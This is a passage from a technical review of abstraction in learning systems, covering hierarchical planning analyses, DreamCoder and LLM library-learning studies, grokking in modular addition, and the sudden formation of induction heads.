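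G(s) = (1 − p + ps)^B.

G(0) is the probability that none of a plan's refinements leads any further. Applying the function again gives G(G(0)), the probability that every line of refinement has ended within two levels. With B = 10 and p = 0.1, these probabilities are 35% and 51%, and the probability approaches 100% as more levels are added. With p = 0.5, both are about 0.1%.

The model conditions on a solution existing, so at least one line must survive to the bottom. Bacchus and Yang then add up the work the planner does on the way there, including all its dead ends. With a hierarchy that deepens as problems get longer, they find that:

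- When p = 1, the work grows in proportion to the solution length, as in Knoblock's analysis.
- When p is below 1/B, it also grows in proportion to the length, because dead ends fail quickly.
- When p = 1/B, there is an extra factor equal to the number of levels, n.
- When p is between 1/B and 1, the extra factor is about (pB)^(n−1).

The intermediate range is the worst because it has many dead ends, which the planner in the model may follow through several levels before they fail. Bacchus and Yang note that B is usually large, so real hierarchies rarely have a p below 1/B.

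The 81-step problem from the previous section shows the size of the effect. It has four levels and takes 2,560 nodes when every plan can be refined. With B = 10, the expected number of nodes is:

| p | Bacchus and Yang's formula | Adjusted for dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14,800 | 14,700 |
| 0.1 | 28,200 | 17,100 |
| 0.5 | 59,300 | 5,100 |
| 0.9 | 20,700 | 2,800 |
| 1 | 2,560 | 2,560 |

The formula needs adjusting because it overstates the time spent on dead ends. It assumes that a plan already known to be a dead end still has probability p of reaching the next level. But if p = 0.9, the chance that a plan reaches the next level and all ten of its refinements then fail immediately is about one in ten billion, so nearly every dead end must have failed at the first step. With the correct conditional probability, the worst case moves to around p = 1/B, where the loss is about sevenfold.

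However, the adjusted figures rely on the model's assumption that refinements fail independently. If an abstract plan goes through a door that nobody can unlock, all its refinements fail for the same reason, possibly several levels down. Bacchus and Yang's higher figures could then be closer to what happens in practice.

Every figure in the table is tiny compared with the 5.8 × 10^48 nodes of blind search. Yet *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992) describes an intermediate range of p where abstraction brings no benefit. Given these figures, that could happen only if the planner's ordinary search was already well guided or the gaps in the plan interacted.

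Under their model, hierarchies are also better when refinement becomes more likely at lower levels, because bad plans then tend to fail before the planner has put much work into them. Their program HIGHPOINT uses information from a testing phase to improve the hierarchies that ALPINE builds, and the improved hierarchies performed significantly better in their experiments.

For learned systems, this suggests that an abstraction could form some time before it improved performance. A network might represent the right subgoals but be unable to carry out most of the plans that use them. Its score would then rise when its execution improved.

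### How hard it is to find the best abstractions

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) requires abstractions to preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn and construct, and reduce planning or learning time. Micro-Hillary learned its macros efficiently, but they were not guaranteed to be the best possible.

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, studied how to find the best *options*, which generalise macros. An option has a set of states where it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a condition for stopping. Their planner uses value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps over all the states, updating its estimate of how good each one is. Without options, information about the goal spreads by one move per sweep, but an option can carry it across many moves at once. The task is to find the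 smallest set of options that lets planning finish within a given number of sweeps.

Jinnai and colleagues proved that finding the fewest options that let planning finish within a given number of sweeps is NP-hard, even when every action's outcome is certain and each option connects just one starting state to one final state. Their proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few lists as possible so that every item appears on at least one. They build a planning problem with a state for each item, a state for each list and a goal beyond the lists. An option from a list's state to the goal lets planning finish within two sweeps for every item on that list. Choosing the fewest options is then the same as choosing the fewest lists, which no algorithm can do in polynomial time for every case unless P = NP.

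Even getting close to the best set of options is hard. When outcomes are certain, the approximation algorithm from Jinnai and colleagues may return more options than necessary, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, and no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP. When outcomes involve chance, the known guarantee is hardly better than that of taking every candidate option. Their algorithms also take longer than solving the original planning problem, so the researchers recommend them for judging faster methods rather than for planning. The results assume the planner already knows what each option does, so they leave out the work of finding that out.

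Because the problem is NP-hard, no efficient method can always find the best set of abstractions (unless P = NP), but useful abstractions may still be common and a learner may still find them early. Korf's program learned a full table of macros in about the time needed to solve one puzzle without them. Puzzles like his have a regular structure, and we can infer little about such problems from a worst-case result.

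The hardness result doesn't predict sudden gains either. A common approximation for set cover repeatedly picks the list that covers the most remaining items. A learner that chose options this way would help the most states with its first choice and fewer with each later one, so it would progress fastest at the start. In the twelve-step example, the learner succeeded within the budget only at the end, because one solution needed all four macros. A late jump is therefore more likely on problems that need several parts at once, whether or not those parts were hard to find.

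## Programs that build their own libraries of reusable parts

The abstraction hypothesis is easier to test on programs that write down their abstractions than on neural networks, because researchers can read what such a program has stored, count how often it uses each part, and remove parts. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that solves problems by writing short programs. In a typical task, the system gets a few examples, such as "Alan Turing" becoming "A.T.", and has to find code that turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H."

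### How DreamCoder learns

DreamCoder starts with a library of basic functions and repeats a cycle of three phases, usually on 100 to 200 training tasks.

DreamCoder first searches for programs that solve each task. A neural network estimates from the task's examples which functions a solution is likely to contain. DreamCoder then tries programs in order of estimated probability until its time runs out, and keeps up to five solutions per task.

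Next, DreamCoder compresses the solutions it has found. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. A compact data structure lets DreamCoder consider about 10^14 equivalent ways of rewriting these programs within minutes. Some of the rewritten versions share a fragment, which programmers call *map*, that applies an operation to each item in a list. DreamCoder adds the fragment to its library and can then use it like any basic function.

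DreamCoder adds a fragment to its library only if doing so shortens the library and the solutions combined. For example, suppose a fragment is 30 symbols long and a call to it takes 5 symbols. If five solutions contain the fragment, storing it reduces the total from 150 symbols to 55. If only one solution contains it, storing it raises the total from 30 to 35, so DreamCoder leaves it out.

The last phase trains the network. Half of the training examples are tasks that DreamCoder has already solved, and the other half are tasks it invents by running random programs built from the library. A hundred real tasks are too few to train the network well, but DreamCoder can invent an unlimited number, and the invented tasks become more varied as the library grows.

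In this search, the solution length is the size of the program, which Ellis and colleagues call depth, and the branching factor is the number of likely functions at each decision, which they call breadth. The library reduces depth but, like any set of macros, increases breadth. The network reduces breadth by giving a low probability to functions that don't suit the task.

### The sorting program

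One of DreamCoder's training tasks was to sort a list of numbers. The system first learned *filter*, which keeps the items that meet a condition. It used filter to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, then used that function to write one that finds the nth largest. After six cycles, it found a sorting program that takes the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This program has five function calls, and the search for it took less than 10 minutes. The same program written in the original functions has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

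This ratio reflects both the library and the network that guided the fast search. By a very rough estimate, the library accounts for most of the reduction in search time, but it wasn't enough on its own. In a separate comparison, brute-force search tested up to 400 million programs per task in 24 hours. At that speed, 10^72 years for 32 calls implies about 400 choices per call. With the same number of choices, a five-call program would take about 70 years to find without the network. It would probably take longer, because the learned library offers more choices than the original one. The network's guidance would have to account for the rest of the reduction.

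DreamCoder also never had to get from its starting functions to a sorting program in one step. It could build each new function from a few calls to functions it already had, and it learned these functions from its solutions to easier tasks. If sorting had been its only task, it would have had no shorter solutions to compress and would probably have failed.

### Does the score rise in steps?

The score on a single task rises in one step, as in the twelve-step example with macros. DreamCoder would keep failing the sorting task while it learned functions to filter a list, find its largest number and find its nth largest, and then it would suddenly succeed.

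Ellis and colleagues describe DreamCoder's knowledge, averaged over many tasks, as growing gradually. They tracked the share of unseen tasks it solved in six domains over 20 cycles. In text editing, it solved 4 of 108 unseen tasks (3.7%) before learning and 86 (79.6%) afterwards. How smoothly the score rises depends on how many of the 82 additional tasks need the same missing part. If they all need different parts, the score rises by about four tasks per cycle. If half of them need the same function, 41 could become solvable in one cycle, and the score would jump by 38 percentage points.

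Many tasks share parts in DreamCoder's library, so a group of tasks can become solvable together. For example, the function map, which applies an operation to every item in a list, helped DreamCoder solve many harder list problems in later cycles. In another experiment, it started from arithmetic and basic list functions and learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and identities within eight cycles. It first found the building blocks of vector algebra, then a general form of the inverse-square law that applies to both gravity and electrostatic force.

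However, the published learning curves average five runs, which would partly hide any jumps. If each run learns the same function in a different cycle, one large step becomes five smaller ones in the average. The average can therefore grow gradually even if single runs jump and nearly every task improves in steps.

### Removing the library or supplying it early

Ellis and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked either the network or the ability to add to the library. The full system solved the most unseen tasks in every domain. The difference was largest in drawing pictures and planning towers of blocks, where the full system solved nearly 100% of tasks and no alternative solved more than 60%. Removing either component therefore removes much of the gain.

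Another version stored whole solutions as new functions, without looking for shared fragments, and it also solved fewer tasks than the full system. This control resembles the random macros in the Rubik's Cube experiment, and it suggests that DreamCoder benefits from what its library contains, not just from having stored code. DreamCoder meets the test of reusable parts almost by design, because storing a fragment that only one solution contains brings no benefit.

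Programs with deeper libraries, in which learned functions call other learned functions, tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence than the removal experiments, because library depth and the number of tasks solved both tend to increase with training.

Learning the library takes a lot of computation. Most of the experiments took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. Starting from a minimal version of the 1959 programming language Lisp, DreamCoder took about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming tasks. While solving them, it rediscovered `map` and other standard functions.

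The compression rule can also choose the wrong abstraction. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that draws a large hexagon. Compression may favour a function for polygons whose sides all have length 3 over one that accepts any length, because the narrower function is shorter. Wong and colleagues added English descriptions such as "large six gon" to the training tasks to guide the system towards useful abstractions. It then learned faster and generalised better in three domains, even on test tasks without descriptions. This is close to supplying an abstraction early to bring a gain forward, but the descriptions also helped to train the search, so the library doesn't account for all of the improvement.

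### Language models that write abstractions for each problem

*RLAD* applies a similar division of labour to language models. One model reads a maths problem and proposes a written abstraction, and another tries to solve the problem with the abstraction in its prompt. The solver receives a reward for a correct answer, and the proposer's reward is the solver's average success rate. A third model checks that the abstraction doesn't give away the answer.

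A solver trained this way might ignore the abstractions. To prevent this, *RLAD* mixes in problems without abstractions but rewards the solver only for solving problems that come with one.

The table gives percent accuracy on three sets of maths problems. The solver is a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, doesn't use abstractions. Scores with abstractions are averages over four proposed abstractions per problem.

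| Solver | AIME 2025, without / with | DeepScaleR Hard, without / with | AMC 2023, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 / 36.3 | 20.2 / 22.1 | 86.4 / 78.0 |
| DAPO | 37.9 / 34.9 | 21.7 / 21.9 | 86.4 / 82.0 |
| RLAD | 38.0 / 42.5 | 23.5 / 24.8 | 87.3 / 88.4 |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the RLAD solver with abstractions scored 4.5 percentage points higher than the DAPO solver without them, a difference of between one and two problems. The RLAD solver reached 48.3% with the best of the four abstractions, but picking the best one requires knowing the answers. *RLAD* claims an average improvement of 44% over DAPO on AIME 2025, but the scores in its table give a relative improvement of 12%, or 27% with the best abstraction.

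Without abstractions, the RLAD solver loses almost all of its advantage on AIME but keeps more than half on DeepScaleR Hard. Training never rewarded the solver for working without abstractions, so a low score without them isn't surprising, even though it looks like a pass on the removal test.

The other two rows show that a solver can be given a useful abstraction and fail to benefit, like a planner that can't refine a good abstract plan. The DAPO solver did worse on AIME with abstractions than without, and the untrained solver lost eight points on AMC. A stronger solver, OpenAI's o4-mini, raised its first-attempt accuracy from 80.4% to 85.8% when given abstractions from the small model's proposer, so a hint can also reveal ability that an ordinary test misses.

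*RLAD* also compares using computation for more abstractions with using it for more attempts. DAPO made all its attempts without abstractions, while RLAD divided the same number of attempts among several abstractions. At one budget, the chance of at least one correct answer was 0.71 for RLAD and 0.65 for DAPO, and at a larger budget it was 0.87 and 0.82. More attempts with the same approach eventually stop helping, and different abstractions lead the solver to try different approaches. However, the two solvers were trained differently, and the number of attempts doesn't include the computation used to write the abstractions.

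RLAD is weak evidence for the abstraction hypothesis because the proposer writes a new abstraction for every problem. The proposer may have learned something reusable, but that knowledge would be in its weights, where nobody can read it the way they can read DreamCoder's library.

### Libraries with little reuse

Other systems give a language model a library that persists from one problem to the next. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas (small proved results) to reuse in proofs that the program Isabelle can check. TroVE stores Python functions for answering maths questions. In their designers' tests, both systems were more accurate with a library than without one.

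Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched both systems' records for reuse. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs, and just one appeared word for word in two proofs. TroVE's final libraries contained 15 functions, and correct answers reused them three times in 3,201 questions (a test for perfect squares once, and a test for prime numbers twice).

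They then tested both systems without reuse. LEGO-Prover solved one fewer problem out of 12 when it could no longer share lemmas between problems. TroVE's accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested when it made the same number of attempts without its library. These experiments are small, but they suggest that the libraries contributed little.

A model could still benefit by adapting an old lemma instead of copying it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, checked for this by measuring how much of each lemma's text reappeared in LEGO-Prover's proofs. Text from retrieved lemmas reappeared more in single proofs than text from other lemmas did, but it was no more likely to reappear in two proofs, which reuse would require.

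LEGO-Prover's apparent gain came from extra computation. Each attempt cost about six times as much as one by a simpler prompting method, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. With GPT-4o and 50 attempts each, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of problems and the simpler method 23.1%. LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% when limited to the simpler method's budget. With the cheaper GPT-4o mini, it did worse than the simpler method even before adjusting for cost.

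*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) found the same for TroVE. In the original comparison, TroVE scored 20% and the method without a library scored 12%. When given the same 15 calls to the language model as TroVE, the method without a library scored 24%. TroVE scored 25% after Sesterhenn and colleagues corrected an error in how it chose its final answer, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

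The problem may extend to agents that write their own tools. According to Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, the paper on one such agent, DynaSaur, reported record results on a test of general assistants but little reuse of the agent's stored tools.

These experiments measure what a stored library adds to the abstractions a language model already has, which can be close to nothing even if the model relies on abstractions constantly. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions used to test TroVE have little in common beyond what Python's standard libraries already provide. Unlike DreamCoder, the model had already learned to use those libraries in its original training, so it gains little from storing its own function for checking whether a number is prime.

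### Theorem provers that reuse their lemmas

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *DreamProver* to overcome this lack of reuse. One of them, Xujie Si, had also worked on both critical studies of LEGO-Prover. DreamProver alternates between proving training theorems and improving its library. To improve the library, it groups similar intermediate results, uses a language model to write a more general lemma for each group, and discards rarely used lemmas. The library stays below 100 lemmas.

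DreamProver clearly did reuse the lemmas it learned. On new problems in three areas of mathematics, it used an average of 58% of them, and they contributed to 71% of its successful proofs. It reused lemmas most often for inequalities, where it used 35 lemmas 93 times, compared with 29 lemmas 37 times in number theory.

DreamProver proved 104 of 154 inequalities with its library and 55 without it. A version that skipped the grouping step built an oversized library and proved only 53, so the utility problem applies here too. Another version, which retrieved lemmas roughly as LEGO-Prover does, proved 61. All these versions used the same language model, so the improvement came from how the system built and selected its library.

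The criticism about computation is harder to dismiss, because Zhang and colleagues didn't give the version without a library extra attempts to match the computation used for learning. Their token counts allow a rough comparison with Hilbert, a system that breaks theorems into parts but keeps no library between problems. On the inequalities, DreamProver generated about as much text as Hilbert, including the text generated to learn the library, and Hilbert proved 89 with the same main language model. A lead of 104 to 89 is much smaller than 104 to 55, but it suggests that the library is worth the computation needed to learn it.

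Many of the stored lemmas are famous results, such as Schur's inequality and Fermat's little theorem, that were almost certainly in the language model's training data. DreamProver therefore probably does more to help the model recall and apply these results than to discover new abstractions.

*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of the library matters. The system had collected 5,546 of its own proofs, and for each of 744 new theorems it showed a language model the eight most relevant ones. This raised the share proved from 49.5% to 53.4%. Eight random proofs from the same library left it at 49.6%, so the gain depends on which proofs the model sees. The effect was much larger on artificial problems where later theorems build on earlier ones. The system solved 19.8% of these with a growing library and 7.3% when Ye and colleagues emptied the library before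 each problem. A library evidently helps more when the problems have more in common.

These two results may differ partly because choosing a lemma is difficult. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) notes that the right lemma can replace a long derivation with a single step, but that recognising it often takes mathematical reasoning, because a useful lemma may share no terms with the theorem it helps to prove.

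AI systems can also write a lot of correct mathematics while reusing parts less than people do. *Lean Census* (2026) compared Mathlib, the main human-built library for the proof checker Lean, with AI-generated libraries. In two of the AI-generated libraries, at least half of the text was in definitions and results that the library used exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib. A typical theorem in Mathlib rested on a chain of 15 earlier references within its area, compared with 3 to 9 in the six other libraries. Mathlib is older and larger, which explains some of the difference in chain length.

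### Timing and problem length

In DreamCoder, the timing fits the hypothesis, because the sorting program appeared after the function it calls to find the nth largest number. But the library and the network both change in every cycle, so the order alone can't show which one made a particular solution possible.

Studies of language-model libraries mostly compare results with and without a finished library, so they can't show whether performance jumped as the library grew. Ye and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they also varied the library's size. The first 1,000 proofs added 3.3 percentage points, and the full 5,546 added 3.9. The benefit came mostly early and then levelled off, with no sign of a threshold at which the library suddenly became useful.

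It is less clear whether the gains are larger on longer problems. When Ye and colleagues removed their system's ability to reuse proved results, it solved 11 of 30 basic Olympiad-style problems instead of 22, and 3 of 30 advanced ones instead of 10. They conclude that reuse matters more for the advanced problems. The proportional loss was larger there (70% against 50%), but the number of problems lost was smaller (7 against 11). Removing the ability to repair failed steps produced the same pattern, so the pattern isn't specific to reuse. The test also compares problems by difficulty, which is only a rough substitute for length.

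One of DreamProver's tests did sort problems by the length of their known proofs. The system built its library on theorems from machine learning theory that had shorter proofs, then attempted 122 with longer ones. It proved 95, while the same language model without DreamProver proved 59 with 32 attempts at each. Lemmas from shorter proofs therefore seem to help with longer ones, as macros from small boards helped Micro-Hillary with larger boards. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the gain on the shorter proofs, so we can't tell whether it grows with length. Part of the gain may also come from DreamProver's ability to break a theorem into parts.

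## Sudden learning inside neural networks during training

In two cases, researchers have worked out in detail what a neural network learned and followed it as it formed. One is a small network that learns to add numbers on a circle. The other is a pair of components that language models use to continue repeated patterns. Performance improved suddenly in both cases.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 is 3 modulo 97. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

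The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved little until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. The improvement could therefore have taken up to nine tenths of the training steps, which makes this example better evidence for a long delay than for a fast jump.

The delay grows quickly as training data shrinks. With plenty of data, the scores on training and unseen entries rise roughly together. On a table for combining permutations of five objects, when the network trained on around 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point of data removed added 40% to 50% to the median time it took to learn the unseen entries. At that rate, removing five points makes the network take five to eight times as long.

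### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network turns each number into a rotation. To add a and b, it combines their rotations and then scores every possible answer c by how well it matches the result. For a given frequency k, the score is

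cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. A single frequency leaves a very narrow margin. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the network's output. When they deleted the five frequencies, the network lost its gain and did no better than chance. When they deleted everything else instead, its error fell by 70%. One small mechanism therefore serves every sum in the table.

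Later studies have confirmed the rotations but found that the details vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce a circuit called the "pizza" instead of Nanda's "clock", and proposes a single abstract algorithm behind both. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes that the frequencies emerge through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, named after the idea that some parts of a network start with luckier random weights than others.

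### The circuit forms before the score rises

Once Nanda and colleagues understood the circuit, they could measure its growth. For one measure, they kept only the five frequencies and recorded the remaining error. For another, they removed the five frequencies and recorded the error on the training pairs, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

In the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary scores on training and unseen pairs hardly changed, but the network relied increasingly on the circuit, even for pairs it had already memorised. Then, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the error on unseen pairs dropped suddenly. By then, the circuit was largely complete, and *weight decay*, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, was removing the memorised answers.

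The delay plausibly occurs because memorised answers help on training pairs but add noise on unseen ones, so a good circuit can be present without determining the output. Similarly, a planner may have good abstractions that barely improve its results because most of its abstract plans fail in execution.

This is mixed evidence for the abstraction hypothesis. The reusable part did form before the jump, but it took 8,000 epochs, and the timing of the jump depended on the removal of memorised answers. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) found a more abrupt internal change. The set of a network's strongest connections changed fastest while its score on unseen pairs was rising. The two findings are compatible, because removing memorised answers would also change which connections are strongest.

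### Supplying the structure early

If the missing structure causes the delay, a network that has it from the start should generalise sooner. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Me Grok for You* by changing how a network receives the numbers in addition modulo 113. The network grokked as usual when the numbers were arbitrary symbols, but when each number was encoded as sines and cosines, it learned the training and unseen pairs at the same time. Codes from an OpenAI text model, which contain general information about numbers, didn't remove the delay.

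An incomplete version of the structure can be enough to remove the delay in generalising. In another task, the label depends on whether two of the inputs have the same sign, and the other 79,998 inputs are noise. A large network fitted its training data by epoch 5 but started to generalise only around epoch 80. Xu and colleagues then trained a network with three neurons, one fewer than it needed to get more than 75% of cases right, and used what it had learned to encode the inputs for the large network. The large network then generalised without the delay.

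Minegishi and colleagues supplied the structure by choosing which connections a network started with. They took a network that had already grokked, kept only its largest weights, reset these to their original random values and trained it again. The second time, it generalised almost as soon as it had learned the training data. When they selected the connections before the first network had grokked, the retrained network did not fully generalise.

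### Other explanations of the delay

Researchers have proposed several explanations of grokking that don't mention abstractions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute it to the overall size of the network's weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data easily, but it does well on unseen data only when its weights are in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights therefore memorises first and generalises after the weights shrink. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

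Weight size can't be the whole explanation. Minegishi and colleagues gave a full network the same overall weight size as their selected connections, and it generalised no faster. Nor did networks with equally few connections chosen by standard methods. Like the random macros on the Rubik's Cube, these controls show that the particular structure matters.

The role of weight decay is less clear. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a training rule that discourages complicated solutions). But Power and colleagues turned weight decay off for their division example, and the network still generalised eventually.

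Another explanation for grokking is a transition from "lazy" to "rich" learning. At first, the network fits the data while its internal features barely change, and it learns new features only later. Xu and colleagues found that grokking persisted even after they carefully tuned the size of the starting weights, which should have shortened the lazy stage. A standard measure of the transition also changed similarly for all four number codes they tested, although only two produced grokking. This suggests that the transition isn't the only cause. This explanation also doesn't compete directly with the abstraction account, since the features learned in the rich stage may be the abstraction.

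*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, which has no internal circuits, and induces it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant inputs. This is the strongest reason not to treat a late rise in performance on unseen data as evidence of a new abstraction unless someone finds the abstraction. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between how quickly a model memorises and how quickly it generalises, which leaves open what the generalising solution consists of.

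### Induction heads

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a component called an *attention head* selects earlier tokens and copies information from them.

If a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an attention head called an *induction head* can make "Dursley" more likely as the next word. A head in an earlier layer has already attached to each token a record of the one before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it followed "Mrs". The induction head searches for a token that followed "Mrs" and finds "Dursley". This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it doesn't rely on a memorised list of common phrases.

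Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured *in-context learning*, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much better it predicted the 500th token than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of natural log probability) to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed constant. This means the probability given to the correct 500th token rose from at most 1.16 times that given to the 50th, on a geometric average, to about 1.5 times. For large models, those 2.5 billion tokens were only 1% to 2% of the training run.

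Induction heads formed in the same period of training, and the models' predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* changed accordingly. The models got better at completing repeats of "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

One-layer models never gained much in-context learning, as expected if it requires one attention head to use the output of another in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that a head could use information about the previous token directly, without an earlier head to supply it. With this change, one-layer models gained the ability, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. This is close to an ideal test of whether supplying a prerequisite early makes an ability appear sooner, although the effect was smaller in large models.

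Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this experiment on their largest models, and had only 15 snapshots of each one's training. They also noted that a model might learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

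### What later removal experiments changed

Newer work has narrowed the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task shown in a prompt. It concluded that function-vector heads drive *few-shot learning*, in which a model learns a task from a few examples.

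The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. On ordinary text, the effect of removing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing. Olsson and colleagues' score compares late tokens with early ones, so it should favour induction heads.

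Induction heads are still essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

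Removing one head at a time can wrongly suggest that induction heads don't matter. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) found that deleting the strongest induction head from a small network lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point, because weaker induction heads made up for the loss.

### Why the heads appear suddenly

Singh and colleagues also studied the jump itself, using a network that saw two labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a third that matched one of them. The network first reached 50% accuracy by choosing between the two labels it was shown, stayed there for a long time, and then rose to 99.99%.

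They divided the circuit into three parts. The first layer links each label to the image before it, the induction head matches the new image to an earlier one, and a copying step passes that earlier image's label to the output. They then trained networks that had some of these parts working perfectly from the start.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Long plateau, then a rise lasting about 200,000 steps |
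| First layer | Matching and copying | A sharper rise, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a rise lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth curve |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth curve |

A plateau followed by a jump appears only when at least two parts are missing. Singh and colleagues explain this with a model in which the output is the product of the parts. In a simplified version, each part is a single number, and a network must learn three numbers whose product is 1, each starting at 0.01. The pressure to increase any one of them is proportional to the product of the other two, which is initially 0.0001. If training adjusts all three continuously, their product takes about 98 units of time to reach one eighth, but less than two more to reach 0.86. If two of the numbers are 1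 from the start, the third reaches 0.86 in about two units, with no plateau.

This mathematics underlies another rival account, in which a plateau is a slow escape from a flat region of the loss (the error that training reduces). That account explains the curve's shape without relying on abstractions, and it would apply to any parts that are useful only in combination. Success came late in the twelve-step example with four macros for a similar reason, but in the network the parts grow together and speed each other up.

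The product model also helps explain the timing. Singh and colleagues found that adding image classes made only matching harder to learn, while adding labels made only copying harder, and either change delayed the jump. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that the time until an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

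### Progress that the score doesn't show

During a plateau, the network could also be searching blindly until it finds a solution by chance, like a planner trying sequences until one turns out to be a useful macro. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* with a task that gives no credit for partial success. The network sees a string of bits and must predict whether a few positions contain an odd or even number of ones, without being told which positions matter. With three hidden positions among 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a guess with two of the three positions right predicts no better than a coin toss.

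Most of the networks showed a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. If they had been searching at random, some would have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million runs. Learning time also depended mainly on a network's starting weights and hardly at all on which random examples it saw. Barak and colleagues show that the relevant positions have a slight advantage in the training signal from the start, and that each step amplifies it. They proved that in an idealised network, the error can stay above 49% for nearly all of this process.

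The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of the string's length, with an exponent proportional to the number of hidden positions. With 30 bits, going from two hidden positions to four raises the number of possible sets from 435 to 27,405. Finding parts that work only together can therefore become exponentially harder as the number of parts grows, even when progress during training is steady.

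In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found similar hidden progress in transformers. They trained the network on new examples at every step, so there were no memorised answers to remove, unlike in grokking. In one task, the network reads 16 numbers and must copy the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. During the plateau, it got the first output right and mostly repeated a single token for the rest, but the share of its attention on the correct inputs was already rising.

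A new network that started with the trained attention weights and number codes didn't plateau. Supplying the number codes alone didn't help, and neither did supplying the layers that do the arithmetic. So the network was slow because it had to learn which numbers to combine. For Xu and colleagues' modular addition, by contrast, the right number codes alone removed the delay. The bottleneck can evidently be in different parts of a network for different tasks.

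### Grokking in language-model training

The clearest experiments all use small networks and artificial tasks. Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so it isn't obvious that they should grok. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten snapshots of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. They report that it occurs, but separately for different groups of data. The model's loss on a group of training texts settled at a low level, and its accuracy on related test questions rose some time later. The delay was longer for harder material.

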